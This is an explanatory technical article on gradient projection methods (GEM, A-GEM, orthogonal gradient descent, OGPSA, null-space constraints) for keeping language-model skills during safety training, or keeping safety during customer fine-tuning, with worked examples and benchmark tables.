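# Gradient projection for protecting skills or safety when language models are trained further

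## What it means to project one training update away from another

Gradient projection is a way to train a neural network toward one goal while limiting the damage to another goal that earlier training achieved. At each step, the training code computes a proposed change to the network's weights, removes the part that points along directions the earlier goal depends on, and applies the rest. The technique comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn tasks one after another and tend to forget the earlier ones. Researchers now use it on large language models, where the two goals are usually safety (declining to help with harmful requests) and skill (reasoning, following instructions, or a customer's particular task).

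### Losses, gradients and the ways of fine-tuning

A language model is a function that assigns probabilities to the next word or word-piece of a text, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The gradient of a loss lists its slope with respect to each weight, so it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. With weights $\theta$, gradient $g$ and step size $\eta$, the step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$.

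After a model is pretrained on a very large body of text, fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller dataset with a narrower aim. Fine-tuning can change every weight, but many practitioners train a LoRA adapter instead. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes the original weights and trains only a pair of thin matrices per layer, whose product is added to the layer's weight matrix. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cuts the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

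*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, explains the three kinds of training objective that matter here. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict example answers token by token. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. In reinforcement learning from a reward, the model writes its own answers, a scoring function (often a second network trained on human comparisons) scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Each objective produces a gradient, so the same projection rule can be applied to all three.

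### Two tasks with the roles reversed

Task (a) is to train a model for safety without losing general skill. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on a reward model. The resulting model followed instructions much better than the original GPT-3 but did worse on reading comprehension, a sentence-completion benchmark and French-to-English translation. They described this as an example of an alignment tax, the general capability a model loses through alignment training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the tax throughout the training of a small open model. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved for a time and then got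 worse too.

Safety training can reduce some abilities more than others. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, supervised safety training. Its score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 44.83 to 90.48. Its score on IFEval, which tests obedience to explicit instructions, dropped from 64.33 to 57.30, but its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by only about 1.5 points. Sun and colleagues attribute such losses partly to interference between gradients, which projection can reduce, and partly to causes it can't address, including poor data, a badly specified objective and badly calibrated refusals.

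Task (b) is to train a model on a user's task without losing safety. This matters commercially because model providers sell fine-tuning on data that customers supply. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety training, though less than malicious ones do. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured the effect by attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing, as scored by a classifier. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate was 1.5% before fine-tuning. Training on a set of school mathematics problems raised it to 7.6% after five passes and 14.5% after twenty. Training on a set of database queries raised it to 28.5% after five passes and 45% after twenty. Five passes over one hundred deliberately harmful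 examples raised it to 95.5%.

The mathematics is the same for both tasks. In task (a), the update comes from the safety objective and the skill needs protection. In task (b), the update comes from the user's task and safety needs protection.

### The formula

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss that training is lowering. Let $L_r$ be the protected loss, computed on a small dataset that stands for the behaviour to be retained, and let $r$ be its gradient, the reference gradient. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, a first-order expansion gives

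$$L_r(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_r(\theta) + r \cdot \Delta .$$

An ordinary training step has $\Delta = -\eta g$, so the protected loss changes by about $-\eta\,(r \cdot g)$. If the dot product $r \cdot g$ is positive, the step lowers both losses. If it is negative, the step raises the protected loss while lowering the other one, which is called gradient conflict.

To hold the protected loss still, the step must satisfy $r \cdot \Delta = 0$. So subtract from $g$ some multiple $c$ of $r$, and choose $c$ to make the dot product vanish: $r \cdot (g - c\,r) = 0$ gives $c = (g \cdot r)/(r \cdot r)$. The projected gradient is therefore

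$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r .$$

$-g'$ lowers the training loss fastest among all directions that leave $L_r$ unchanged to first order. Sun and colleagues prove this by splitting $g$ into a part along $r$ and a part perpendicular to it. Any such direction has zero dot product with the part along $r$, so only the perpendicular part can contribute to descent. A step of fixed length therefore lowers the loss most when it points directly opposite the perpendicular part.

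The same argument holds for several reference gradients, but removing the update's component along each one in turn is not enough, because removing the second component can bring back some of the first unless the two gradients are perpendicular. The usual solution is to build a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the reference gradients, stack these protected directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, and compute $g' = g - U(U^\top g)$.

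### A worked example

In a model with only two weights that is learning a customer's task, the task gradient might be $g = (1, -3)$ and the safety gradient $r = (1, 1)$.

The dot product of the task gradient $(1,-3)$ and the safety gradient $(1,1)$ is $1 - 3 = -2$, so the gradients conflict. Their lengths are $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the cosine of the angle between them is $-2/\sqrt{20} \approx -0.45$. To project the task gradient, we subtract $-2/2 = -1$ times the safety gradient, which gives $(1,-3) + (1,1) = (2,-2)$. The projected gradient's dot product with the safety gradient is $2 - 2 = 0$.

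With a step size of 0.1, the original step would have lowered the task loss by about 1.0 and raised the safety loss by about 0.2. The projected step lowers the task loss by about 0.8 and, to first order, leaves the safety loss unchanged. The removed part of the gradient has length 1.41, and the remaining part has length 2.83. Projection differs from freezing weights, since the first weight now moves twice as far as it would have without projection.

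The length of the removed piece, as a share of the original gradient, equals the absolute value of the cosine. In real models that share is small. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine between the user-task gradient and a safety gradient as more harmful examples were mixed into the user's data. It was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 with a quarter, and −0.16 when all the data was harmful. Even at −0.16, the projected gradient keeps almost 99% of its length, although the removed piece accounts for the original gradient's entire first-order effect on safety.

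It is less clear how often harmless data produces conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that the cosine for mathematics and code data was close to zero and mostly negative, whereas Yi and colleagues measured 0.02 for clean data, which indicates no conflict. The two groups used different models, data and safety examples, any of which might explain the difference. The difference matters because a rule that projects only when there is conflict does nothing when the cosine is positive.

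### What "to first order" leaves out

First-order preservation means leaving a loss unchanged up to the linear term of its expansion. The loss surface curves, so a step that is perpendicular to the slope at its starting point can still end somewhere higher. Zhang and colleagues put a bound on this. If the slope of the safety loss changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of distance, one projected step raises that loss by at most

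$$\frac{L_s\,\eta^2}{2}\,\lVert g' \rVert^2 .$$

With $L_s = 1$ in the two-weight example, a step size of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.04, well below the 0.2 of harm that the projection avoided. At a step size of 1, the bound is 4 and the avoided harm is only 2, so the projection may no longer help much. Over a whole run, their bound on the total drift is roughly proportional to the step size for a given amount of progress on the task, plus a noise term that grows with the number of steps. Their proof covers plain gradient descent with a projection at every step. Their experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step, and projected only when the gradients conflicted, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of where drift comes from than as a guarantee for the trained models.

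### Always, or only on conflict

Suppose the task gradient in the example had been $(3, 1)$ instead. Its dot product with the safety gradient is 4, so learning the task would improve safety as a side effect. Projecting it anyway gives $(1, -1)$, which removes the improvement in safety and four fifths of the progress on the task.

This is the argument for projecting only when gradients conflict, as Yi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do. They follow *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). Its method, PCGrad, introduced gradient surgery, which edits one objective's gradient when it conflicts with another's. PCGrad leaves agreeing gradients alone so that tasks can help each other. Yu and colleagues also cautioned that conflict does no harm by itself when the aim is to lower the sum of the losses, since a small gradient step on the sum lowers it even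 then. When a model is fine-tuned on a customer's data, though, the safety loss is often not in the sum, so nothing counteracts an update that conflicts with safety.

Sun and colleagues project at every step. Their proof that the projected direction is the steepest assumes that the protected losses must stay level. If those losses may also fall, the original gradient is steeper whenever following it would lower them too. Still, always projecting avoids relying on the sign of the dot product between the new gradient and a protected one, which is unreliable near zero when the reference sample is small or outdated.

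### Protecting a loss or protecting a layer's outputs

The methods so far use gradient directions to protect a loss, which is a single number. The other approach protects a layer's output. A linear layer turns an input vector $x$ (its activations) into $Wx$, and a change $\Delta W$ to the weight matrix leaves that output unchanged exactly when $\Delta W\,x = 0$. Requiring this for a stored set of inputs is called a null-space constraint, and the protected directions are then in activation space.

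This protection is stricter than a gradient constraint. It keeps the layer's whole output vector fixed rather than a single number, and it holds for a step of any size because the layer is linear in its weights. But it holds only for the stored inputs and their linear combinations, and only if changes in earlier layers do not alter this layer's inputs.

### The alternatives

Replay mixes old data into the new training. Ouyang and colleagues added updates that raised the probability of pretraining text, which greatly reduced regressions without lowering human preference scores. However, replay may cover little of the old data. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pretraining data as alignment data, but this was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining set. Drift penalties add a term to the loss that grows as the weights, or the output probabilities, move away from those of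 the old model. They discourage helpful changes as well as harmful ones. Weight averaging interpolates between the models before and after training, $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta$. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, it gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all the other methods they compared, including replay and drift penalties. It can also weaken the intended effect of the training. When Sun and colleagues averaged their safety-trained Qwen model with the original, its StrongReject score fell from 90.48 to 66.65. Projection differs from all of these methods because it restricts the direction of the update rather than its size, and it works only as well as the estimate of which directions matter.

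### The choices, in order

1. What to protect. Neither "safety" nor "general skill" is one loss, and a projection protects only the behaviour its reference data represents. Sun and colleagues keep separate reference sets for helpfulness and truthfulness for this reason.

2. How to estimate the protected directions. One can use gradients or activations, from more or less data, and recompute them more or less often. Zhang and colleagues take the gradient of a single refusal at every step. Yi and colleagues draw batches from 100 safety examples. Sun and colleagues found 100 to 200 examples per direction enough, and recomputed the directions every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in supervised fine-tuning.

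3. When and where to project. The projection can act at every step, only on conflict, or once on a finished adapter. It can act on the raw gradient or on the update that comes out of the optimizer, and these differ, because Adam's rescaling can tilt a projected gradient back toward a protected direction.

4. How to check the result. A dot product of zero after projection shows that the code works and little more. The protected loss needs measuring on examples that played no part in the estimate, and the behaviour itself (attack success rate, benchmark scores) needs measuring against an unprotected model that learned the new task equally well, since a model that learned less will usually have forgotten less too.

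## Shielding general skills with reference gradients during safety training

Safety training comes late in a language model's development, when the data that taught its earlier skills is too large to train on again in full. Continual-learning researchers faced the same problem with small image classifiers. Their constraints differ in what they protect and in whether they allow the protected quantity to improve.

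### From past tasks to protected directions

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, store a few examples from every task that the network has finished. Before each step on a new task, their method, GEM, computes the gradient $g_k$ of the loss on each past task's stored examples. It then requires the update gradient $g'$ to satisfy

$$g' \cdot g_k \ge 0 \quad \text{for every past task } k .$$

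A small step along $-g'$ then raises none of the old losses. If the new task's gradient $g$ already meets every constraint, GEM uses it unchanged. Otherwise, GEM replaces $g$ with $g'$, the closest vector that does. Finding $g'$ is a quadratic program (a quadratic objective with linear constraints) with one unknown per weight. An equivalent problem has only one unknown $v_k \ge 0$ per past task, and its solution gives $g' = g + \sum_k v_k g_k$. With a single past task, this reduces to the projection formula, applied only when the two tasks' gradients conflict.

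Because the constraint is an inequality, losses on old tasks can fall. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato preferred this to holding old predictions fixed, which would stop new learning from improving performance on old tasks. On twenty tasks of classifying rotated handwritten digits, GEM's accuracy on earlier tasks ended 5 points higher on average than it had been just after the network learned them, while with ordinary training it ended 8 points lower.

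GEM needs a gradient for every past task at every step. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaced the separate constraints with one, $g' \cdot g_{\text{ref}} \ge 0$, where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient on a random batch drawn from all the stored examples. With only one constraint, the projection formula gives the solution directly. A-GEM ran about 100 times faster than GEM with similar average accuracy.

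Because A-GEM averages the gradients of past tasks, one task's loss can rise even when the average loss does not. Suppose two past tasks have gradients $(3,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, which average to $(1,1)$, and the new task's gradient is $(2,1)$. Its dot product with the average is 3, so A-GEM leaves it unchanged, but its dot product with $(-1,1)$ is $-1$, so the step raises the second task's loss. GEM would change the gradient to $(1.5, 1.5)$, which has dot products of 6 and 0 with the two task gradients. In experiments, Chaudhry and colleagues found that GEM had less forgetting on its worst task, while A-GEM had better average accuracy.

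Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, protect the network's outputs instead of its losses. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each class. When a task ends, their method computes the gradient of the correct class's logit for a sample of the task's examples (200 in their digit experiments). Every later update must be perpendicular to all the stored gradients:

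$$g' \cdot \nabla f_k(x; w_A) = 0 ,$$

where $f_k$ is the logit of the correct class $k$ for example $x$, and $w_A$ stands for the weights at the end of the old task. This is an equality, so to first order the old scores can neither fall nor rise.

Their reason for using logits applies to any method that relies on loss gradients. The gradient of an example's loss is the gradient of the logits multiplied by the prediction error. When the network already gets an example right with confidence, the error is close to zero, and so is the loss gradient. A loss gradient can therefore contain little information about the behaviour the network has learned best.

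Orthogonal Gradient Descent stores gradients instead of old data, but those gradients were computed at the old weights and go out of date as training continues. Farajtabar and colleagues assumed that the weights would stay close enough for this not to matter, and found that large learning rates hurt the method. After training on five tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, its accuracy on the first task was 79.5%, against 85.5% for A-GEM and 60.6% for ordinary training. On the second, third and fourth tasks it matched or slightly beat A-GEM. Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that the method resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealized setting in which the gradients of the network's outputs stay fixed during training. Their experiments suggested that changes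 in those gradients are an important factor when the method runs on real networks.

### The OGPSA procedure

Sun and colleagues call their method Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA). It uses loss gradients from small stored datasets, as GEM does, and it imposes equality constraints and projects at every step, as Orthogonal Gradient Descent does. Unlike Orthogonal Gradient Descent, it recomputes its protected directions during training, which is possible because a developer doing safety training can keep the reference data. The procedure has five steps.

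1. Choose the reference sets. For helpfulness, Sun and colleagues took 200 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with several scored answers each, and used the highest-scoring answer. For truthfulness, they took 200 questions from HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones. In DPO, the lowest-scoring or hallucinated answer serves as the worse half of each pair. They put the hallucinated answers into the same format as the correct ones, so that the model could not tell them apart by format.

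2. Compute the reference gradients. Every $K$ steps, the training code computes the gradient of each reference loss at the current weights, giving $g_h$ for helpfulness and $g_t$ for truthfulness.

3. Build the basis. The Gram-Schmidt process turns these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors. It sets $u_1 = g_h / \lVert g_h \rVert$, removes the part of $g_t$ that lies along $u_1$ to get $v = g_t - (g_t \cdot u_1)\,u_1$, and sets $u_2 = v / \lVert v \rVert$. If $\lVert v \rVert$ is below a cutoff $\delta$, the code treats the truthfulness gradient as redundant and drops it.

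4. Subtract. At every training step, the code computes the safety gradient $g$ and replaces it with $g' = g - (g \cdot u_1)\,u_1 - (g \cdot u_2)\,u_2$.

5. Update the weights with $g'$, and return to step 2 after $K$ steps.

A model with three weights shows why the basis is needed. Let $g_h = (2,0,0)$, $g_t = (1,1,0)$ and $g = (-3,1,2)$. Gram-Schmidt gives $u_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $u_2 = (0,1,0)$, so the projected gradient is $(0,0,2)$, which is perpendicular to both reference gradients. Without Gram-Schmidt, removing the component of $g$ along $g_h$ gives $(0,1,2)$, and then removing the component along $g_t$ gives $(-0.5, 0.5, 2)$. This last vector has a dot product of $-1$ with $g_h$, so the step would still raise the helpfulness loss.

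The cutoff tests only the length of the remainder $v$, so it is an imperfect way to detect redundant reference gradients. A short reference gradient can fall below $\delta$ even though it points in a new direction, while two long, nearly parallel gradients can leave a remainder above $\delta$ that is mostly sampling noise. Dividing $\lVert v \rVert$ by $\lVert g_t \rVert$ before the comparison would fix both problems. This matters more with many reference sets, because with two directions in a model of several billion weights, projecting out an unnecessary one removes very little of the safety gradient.

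### Why the projected step is the steepest one allowed

The argument for a single reference gradient carries over to several. Let $S$ be the space they span, and split the safety gradient into $g = g_\parallel + g_\perp$, with $g_\parallel$ inside $S$ and $g_\perp$ perpendicular to it. For a small move along a unit vector $v$ that satisfies the constraints, the safety loss changes at the rate

$$g \cdot v = g_\perp \cdot v \ge -\lVert g_\perp \rVert .$$

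The lower limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the absolute value of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. Equality holds only when $v = -g_\perp / \lVert g_\perp \rVert$, the direction of the projected step. The proof requires $g_\perp \neq 0$.

The result identifies the best allowed direction but doesn't guarantee that it lowers the safety loss by much. A projected gradient step lowers the loss by about $\eta \lVert g_\perp \rVert^2$, compared with $\eta \lVert g \rVert^2$ for the original step. If most of the safety gradient lay inside $S$, safety training would become very slow, even though the theorem would still hold.

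The constraints in OGPSA are also approximate. They are exact only at steps where the code has just recomputed the basis, and only for the reference examples it used. At the steps in between, the basis was computed from earlier weights. The proof also assumes that the weights move along $-g'$, but Sun, Zhang and colleagues train with AdamW in the method's code repository, *OGPSA*, and AdamW's steps can point in other directions.

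Finally, the theorem covers only reference losses, so experiments are needed to test whether holding the loss steady on 400 examples also preserves scores on an instruction-following benchmark.

### Results on ten benchmarks

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts with answers labelled for safety. GPT-4o-mini wrote a refusal for each example. This refusal was the target answer in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the better answer in DPO, where the worse answer was the most unsafe one in the original data. The team made three passes over the data in SFT and one in DPO, and also ran SFT followed by DPO.

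Four benchmarks measure safety. Three count refusals: the unsafe half of XSTest, toxic messages from real users in WildChat, and the stereotype questions in Do-Not-Answer. The fourth, StrongReject, scores answers to harmful requests. Its score here is an average over two jailbreaks, which are rewordings meant to get past a model's refusals. One uses an attacking model that keeps revising the prompt, and the other uses persuasive misrepresentation. Without a jailbreak, most of the trained models scored near the maximum.

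The remaining six measure general ability. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HHH tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers. AdvGLUE tests language understanding on adversarially altered text. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests instruction following. Higher scores are better on all ten.

Scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

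| Benchmark | Before | SFT | SFT + OGPSA | DPO | DPO + OGPSA | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then DPO + OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 88.50 | 83.00 | 86.00 | 81.00 | 95.00 | 87.00 | 91.50 |
| WildChat | 15.80 | 50.00 | 47.00 | 42.80 | 38.40 | 59.40 | 45.80 |
| Stereotype | 89.85 | 89.08 | 92.53 | 70.31 | 75.86 | 72.61 | 88.12 |
| StrongReject | 56.59 | 97.27 | 94.81 | 97.66 | 85.89 | 99.87 | 94.48 |
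| SimpleQA | 1.90 | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.25 | 3.05 | 0.28 | 3.28 |
| GPQA | 22.90 | 24.58 | 25.59 | 23.57 | 23.57 | 26.94 | 27.95 |
| MMLU | 71.07 | 70.00 | 70.93 | 66.21 | 71.57 | 69.00 | 70.00 |
| IFEval | 67.28 | 57.12 | 60.26 | 41.22 | 63.77 | 43.25 | 57.67 |
| HHH | 86.61 | 87.89 | 89.18 | 77.92 | 83.71 | 84.53 | 84.98 |
| AdvGLUE | 46.30 | 41.92 | 43.59 | 33.17 | 49.59 | 34.51 | 43.73 |

Scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

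| Benchmark | Before | SFT | SFT + OGPSA | DPO | DPO + OGPSA | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then DPO + OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 65.50 | 87.00 | 87.50 | 87.00 | 94.50 | 92.50 | 90.50 |
| WildChat | 16.00 | 64.20 | 57.60 | 41.40 | 49.40 | 65.80 | 63.60 |
| Stereotype | 96.74 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.47 | 99.23 | 99.62 | 100.00 |
| StrongReject | 44.83 | 90.48 | 87.37 | 63.60 | 72.64 | 95.53 | 97.14 |
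| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.79 | 3.61 | 1.57 | 3.35 | 0.53 | 3.03 |
| GPQA | 34.18 | 34.18 | 34.68 | 31.31 | 34.51 | 30.98 | 31.31 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.00 | 73.21 | 73.43 | 72.79 | 72.14 | 70.64 |
| IFEval | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.03 | 63.22 | 63.40 | 51.94 | 63.96 |
| HHH | 88.77 | 88.34 | 89.97 | 87.52 | 90.68 | 88.36 | 88.98 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.55 | 69.48 | 69.72 | 74.60 | 74.05 | 66.92 | 72.35 |

The evidence for the method is clearest for instruction following. SFT followed by DPO lowered Llama's IFEval score by 24 points and Qwen's by 12. Projection recovered almost all of Qwen's loss but only 60% of Llama's, leaving Llama almost ten points below its original score.

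Projection did not protect some skills. After SFT, Qwen's AdvGLUE score was about eight points below its starting value with or without projection. Its MMLU score after SFT and DPO was lower with projection (70.64) than without it (72.14).

Projection had mixed effects on safety. On Llama, it lowered the StrongReject and WildChat scores in all three settings. StrongReject fell most in DPO, from 97.66 to 85.89, and WildChat fell most in SFT followed by DPO, from 59.40 to 45.80. On Qwen, projected DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO on all four safety benchmarks. The steepest-descent result gives no reason to expect this gain, since removing part of the safety gradient can only slow the fall of the safety loss at a given step. The cause is unclear, and Sun and colleagues report no error bars, so it is hard to say how much of the gain is due to chance.

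On smaller Qwen models, projection helped more where DPO alone had lowered the IFEval score more. For the model with 0.5 billion weights, DPO reduced the score from 22.55 to 16.08, but with projection it was 22.37. For the model with 3 billion weights, DPO reduced the score only from 54.71 to 52.49, and with projection it was 52.87.

### Comparison with merging, LoRA and replay

Sun and colleagues also tried three simpler remedies: averaging the trained weights with the original ones (merging), training a LoRA adapter, and mixing 10,000 UltraFeedback examples into the safety data (replay). After SFT followed by DPO, the scores were:

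| Method | Llama StrongReject | Llama WildChat | Llama SimpleQA | Llama IFEval | Qwen StrongReject | Qwen WildChat | Qwen SimpleQA | Qwen IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.87 | 59.40 | 0.28 | 43.25 | 95.53 | 65.80 | 0.53 | 51.94 |
| Merging | 83.29 | 36.00 | 1.04 | 62.11 | 73.44 | 50.00 | 1.62 | 60.44 |
| LoRA | 99.93 | 80.80 | 0.07 | 16.82 | 100.00 | 69.85 | 0.00 | 29.39 |
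| Replay | 75.73 | 17.60 | 4.05 | 59.15 | 73.16 | 35.20 | 3.49 | 56.93 |
| OGPSA | 94.48 | 45.80 | 3.28 | 57.67 | 97.14 | 63.60 | 3.03 | 63.96 |

On Qwen, OGPSA beat merging on all four of these benchmarks and beat replay on all but SimpleQA. On Llama, merging and replay both preserved instruction following better than OGPSA but lost much more safety, so the better choice depends on how a developer weighs the two. Merging can also be tuned, since averaging in less of the original model would keep more safety and less skill. The comparison includes each alternative at only one setting, which is not enough to show that projection gives the better trade-off at every balance of safety and skill.

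Replay sometimes cancelled the safety training almost entirely. After DPO with replay, Llama's StrongReject score was 57.28, compared with 56.59 before any safety training.

The LoRA results are weak evidence about LoRA in general, because Sun and colleagues trained the adapters with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, a hundred times the $10^{-6}$ they used for the full weights. A Llama model that refuses 80.8% of toxic messages and scores 16.82 on IFEval may simply have had too much refusal training.

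### Choosing the settings

The ablations, all on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, vary one setting at a time. They are most useful where the difference is several points or appears in both SFT and DPO.

The refresh interval matters most. When Sun and colleagues computed the directions only once, at the start of DPO, SimpleQA ended at 1.50, close to the 1.57 from ordinary DPO. The same happened in SFT, where SimpleQA was 1.02 without a refresh and 0.79 without projection, and IFEval was 58.04 and 57.30 respectively. Farajtabar and colleagues accepted this weakness when they stored old gradients, and here it appeared within a DPO run of only about 78 steps (one pass over 10,000 examples in batches of 128).

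Refreshing very often also lowers some scores. In DPO, as the refresh interval shortened from 10 steps to 5 and then 2, StrongReject rose from 65.04 to 72.64 and 80.59, and SimpleQA rose from 2.91 to 3.35 and 3.49. But IFEval fell from 63.40 with a refresh every 5 steps to 59.89 with one every 2. MMLU drifted down as refreshes became more frequent, from 74.93 with none to 72.36 with one every 2 steps. In SFT, it fell from 73.29 with none to 71.36 with one every 5 steps. Refreshing every 5 steps for DPO and every 30 for SFT is a reasonable starting point. On a run of a different length, it may be safer to keep the number of refreshes similar, at about sixteen for DPO and eight for SFT.

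The number of reference examples matters less. In DPO, using 50, 100, 150 or 200 examples per direction gave SimpleQA scores between 3.24 and 3.37. The corresponding IFEval scores were 61.18, 64.33, 61.92 and 63.40, and the variation looks like noise of a point or two. In SFT, MMLU improved from 71.71 with 50 examples to 73.21 with 150 or 200, which is a modest reason to use more than 50.

The sample-size results also show that small gaps should be read with caution. The main results for Qwen after SFT appear to combine two runs from this ablation. The HHH score of 89.97 and StrongReject score of 87.37 match the run with 150 reference examples, while the SimpleQA score of 3.61 matches the run with 200. HHH was only 87.07 in the run with 200, so fifty extra examples moved it by almost three points.

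The reference gradient can be a single average over both reference sets, as in A-GEM, or a separate direction for each set. In DPO, two directions scored 63.40 on IFEval and 90.68 on HHH, against 61.00 and 89.21 for the average, with almost identical SimpleQA scores. In SFT, the average scored slightly higher on IFEval (63.40 against 63.03) and HHH (88.74 against 87.07). Two directions are a sensible default because they rule out sacrificing one skill for another, but these scores do not establish that they work better.

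The choice of reference data makes a larger difference. With only the helpfulness direction, SimpleQA reached 1.94 in DPO and 1.16 in SFT. With only the truthfulness direction, it reached 3.17 and 3.70, and IFEval in SFT was also higher, at 62.85 compared with 58.04. In the OGPSA repository, the example SFT command lists both reference sets, but the DPO command lists only UltraFeedback, the weaker choice for SimpleQA.

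Surprisingly, though, the reference data need not resemble the skill it protects. Sun and colleagues replaced both standard reference sets with 200 school math problems from GSM8K and repeated the SFT run. The model scored 3.44 on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, close to the 3.61 it scored with the standard sets. Its IFEval score was 60.63, compared with 57.30 without protection.

SimpleQA scores may have fallen because the models became reluctant to answer, not because they lost facts. The safety data taught them only to refuse, and a gradient from any set of directly answered questions would oppose learning to refuse such questions. Llama's scores fit this explanation, since projected training raised its SimpleQA score from 1.90 to between 2.88 and 3.28, and a constraint that only keeps losses constant cannot add knowledge. Counting unnecessary refusals on the safe half of XSTest, which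 contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, would help test this, but Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe half.

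## Shielding general skills with a null space built from activations

OGPSA needs reference answers to compute its losses and must recompute its directions as the weights change. A null-space constraint needs only recorded activations from general text, collected before safety training begins.

### Weight changes that leave a layer's outputs alone

Take a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, whose inputs are vectors of length $d$. A sample of general text with $N$ tokens (words or word-pieces) gives the layer $N$ input vectors, which we stack as the columns of a matrix $K$. The layer's outputs for that text are $WK$. If safety training changes the weights by a matrix $D$, the outputs become

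$$(W + D)K = WK + DK ,$$

so they stay the same exactly when $DK = 0$. Each entry of $DK$ is the dot product of one row of $D$ with one stored input, so every row of $D$ has to be perpendicular to every stored input. The vectors that meet this condition make up the null space of $K$ (strictly, its left null space).

$K$ gains a column with every token, so it soon becomes too large to handle. $KK^\top$ always has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, and the code can build it by adding $kk^\top$ for one input $k$ at a time. $KK^\top$ can replace $K$ because the two have the same null space. If $DK = 0$, then $DKK^\top = 0$. Conversely, if $DKK^\top = 0$, multiplying on the right by $D^\top$ gives $(DK)(DK)^\top = 0$. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the rows of $DK$, so every row is zero.

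$KK^\top$ is symmetric, so it has $d$ mutually perpendicular eigenvectors of length one. The eigenvalue of an eigenvector $u$ is

$$\lambda = \sum_j (u \cdot k_j)^2 ,$$

the total squared component of the stored inputs along $u$. If it is zero, no stored input has any component in that direction. Stacking the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$ gives the projection matrix $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$, and replacing $D$ with $DP$ removes every part of the change that would alter a stored output. The other eigenvectors are the protected directions.

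### An example with three coordinates

Suppose the stored inputs are $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$. Then

$$KK^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about 2.62, 0.38 and 0. The eigenvector for zero is $(0,0,1)$, so only the third coordinate is free.

If a training step would change one row of $W$ by $(2,1,5)$, the layer's output would shift by 2 for the first stored input and by 3 for the second. Projection turns the change into $(0,0,5)$, which shifts neither output. The projected change also leaves the output unchanged for any linear combination of the two inputs, such as $(3,-2,0)$.

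The input $(0,1,1)$ was not in the sample and has a component along the free coordinate. The projected change shifts its output by 5, only slightly less than the 6 without projection. So the method protects a skill only to the extent that the skill's activations resemble the stored ones.

The constraint can extend from one layer to the whole network. If the first layer's outputs on the stored text do not change, the second layer's inputs do not change either, and so on through the later layers. When every trained matrix obeys its own constraint and all other parameters stay frozen, the model computes the same probabilities on the stored text after any number of steps, and the stored activations stay accurate. In practice, small changes in an early layer's outputs alter the inputs to later layers, whose constraints were built from the old inputs.

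### From image classifiers to edited facts

The construction comes from *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021), which starts from the form of a linear layer's gradient. For one training example, the gradient is $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the error vector backpropagated from the layers above. Every row is a multiple of $x$, so a gradient step on a new task disturbs an old task only through the directions that the two tasks' inputs share.

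The same formula shows that protection also limits learning. Projecting $\delta x^\top$ gives $\delta (Px)^\top$, so a new example can change the weights only through the part of its input orthogonal to the stored inputs. In the three-coordinate example, the input $(0,1,1)$ can train only the weights on the third coordinate, and $(1,2,0)$ cannot train the layer at all.

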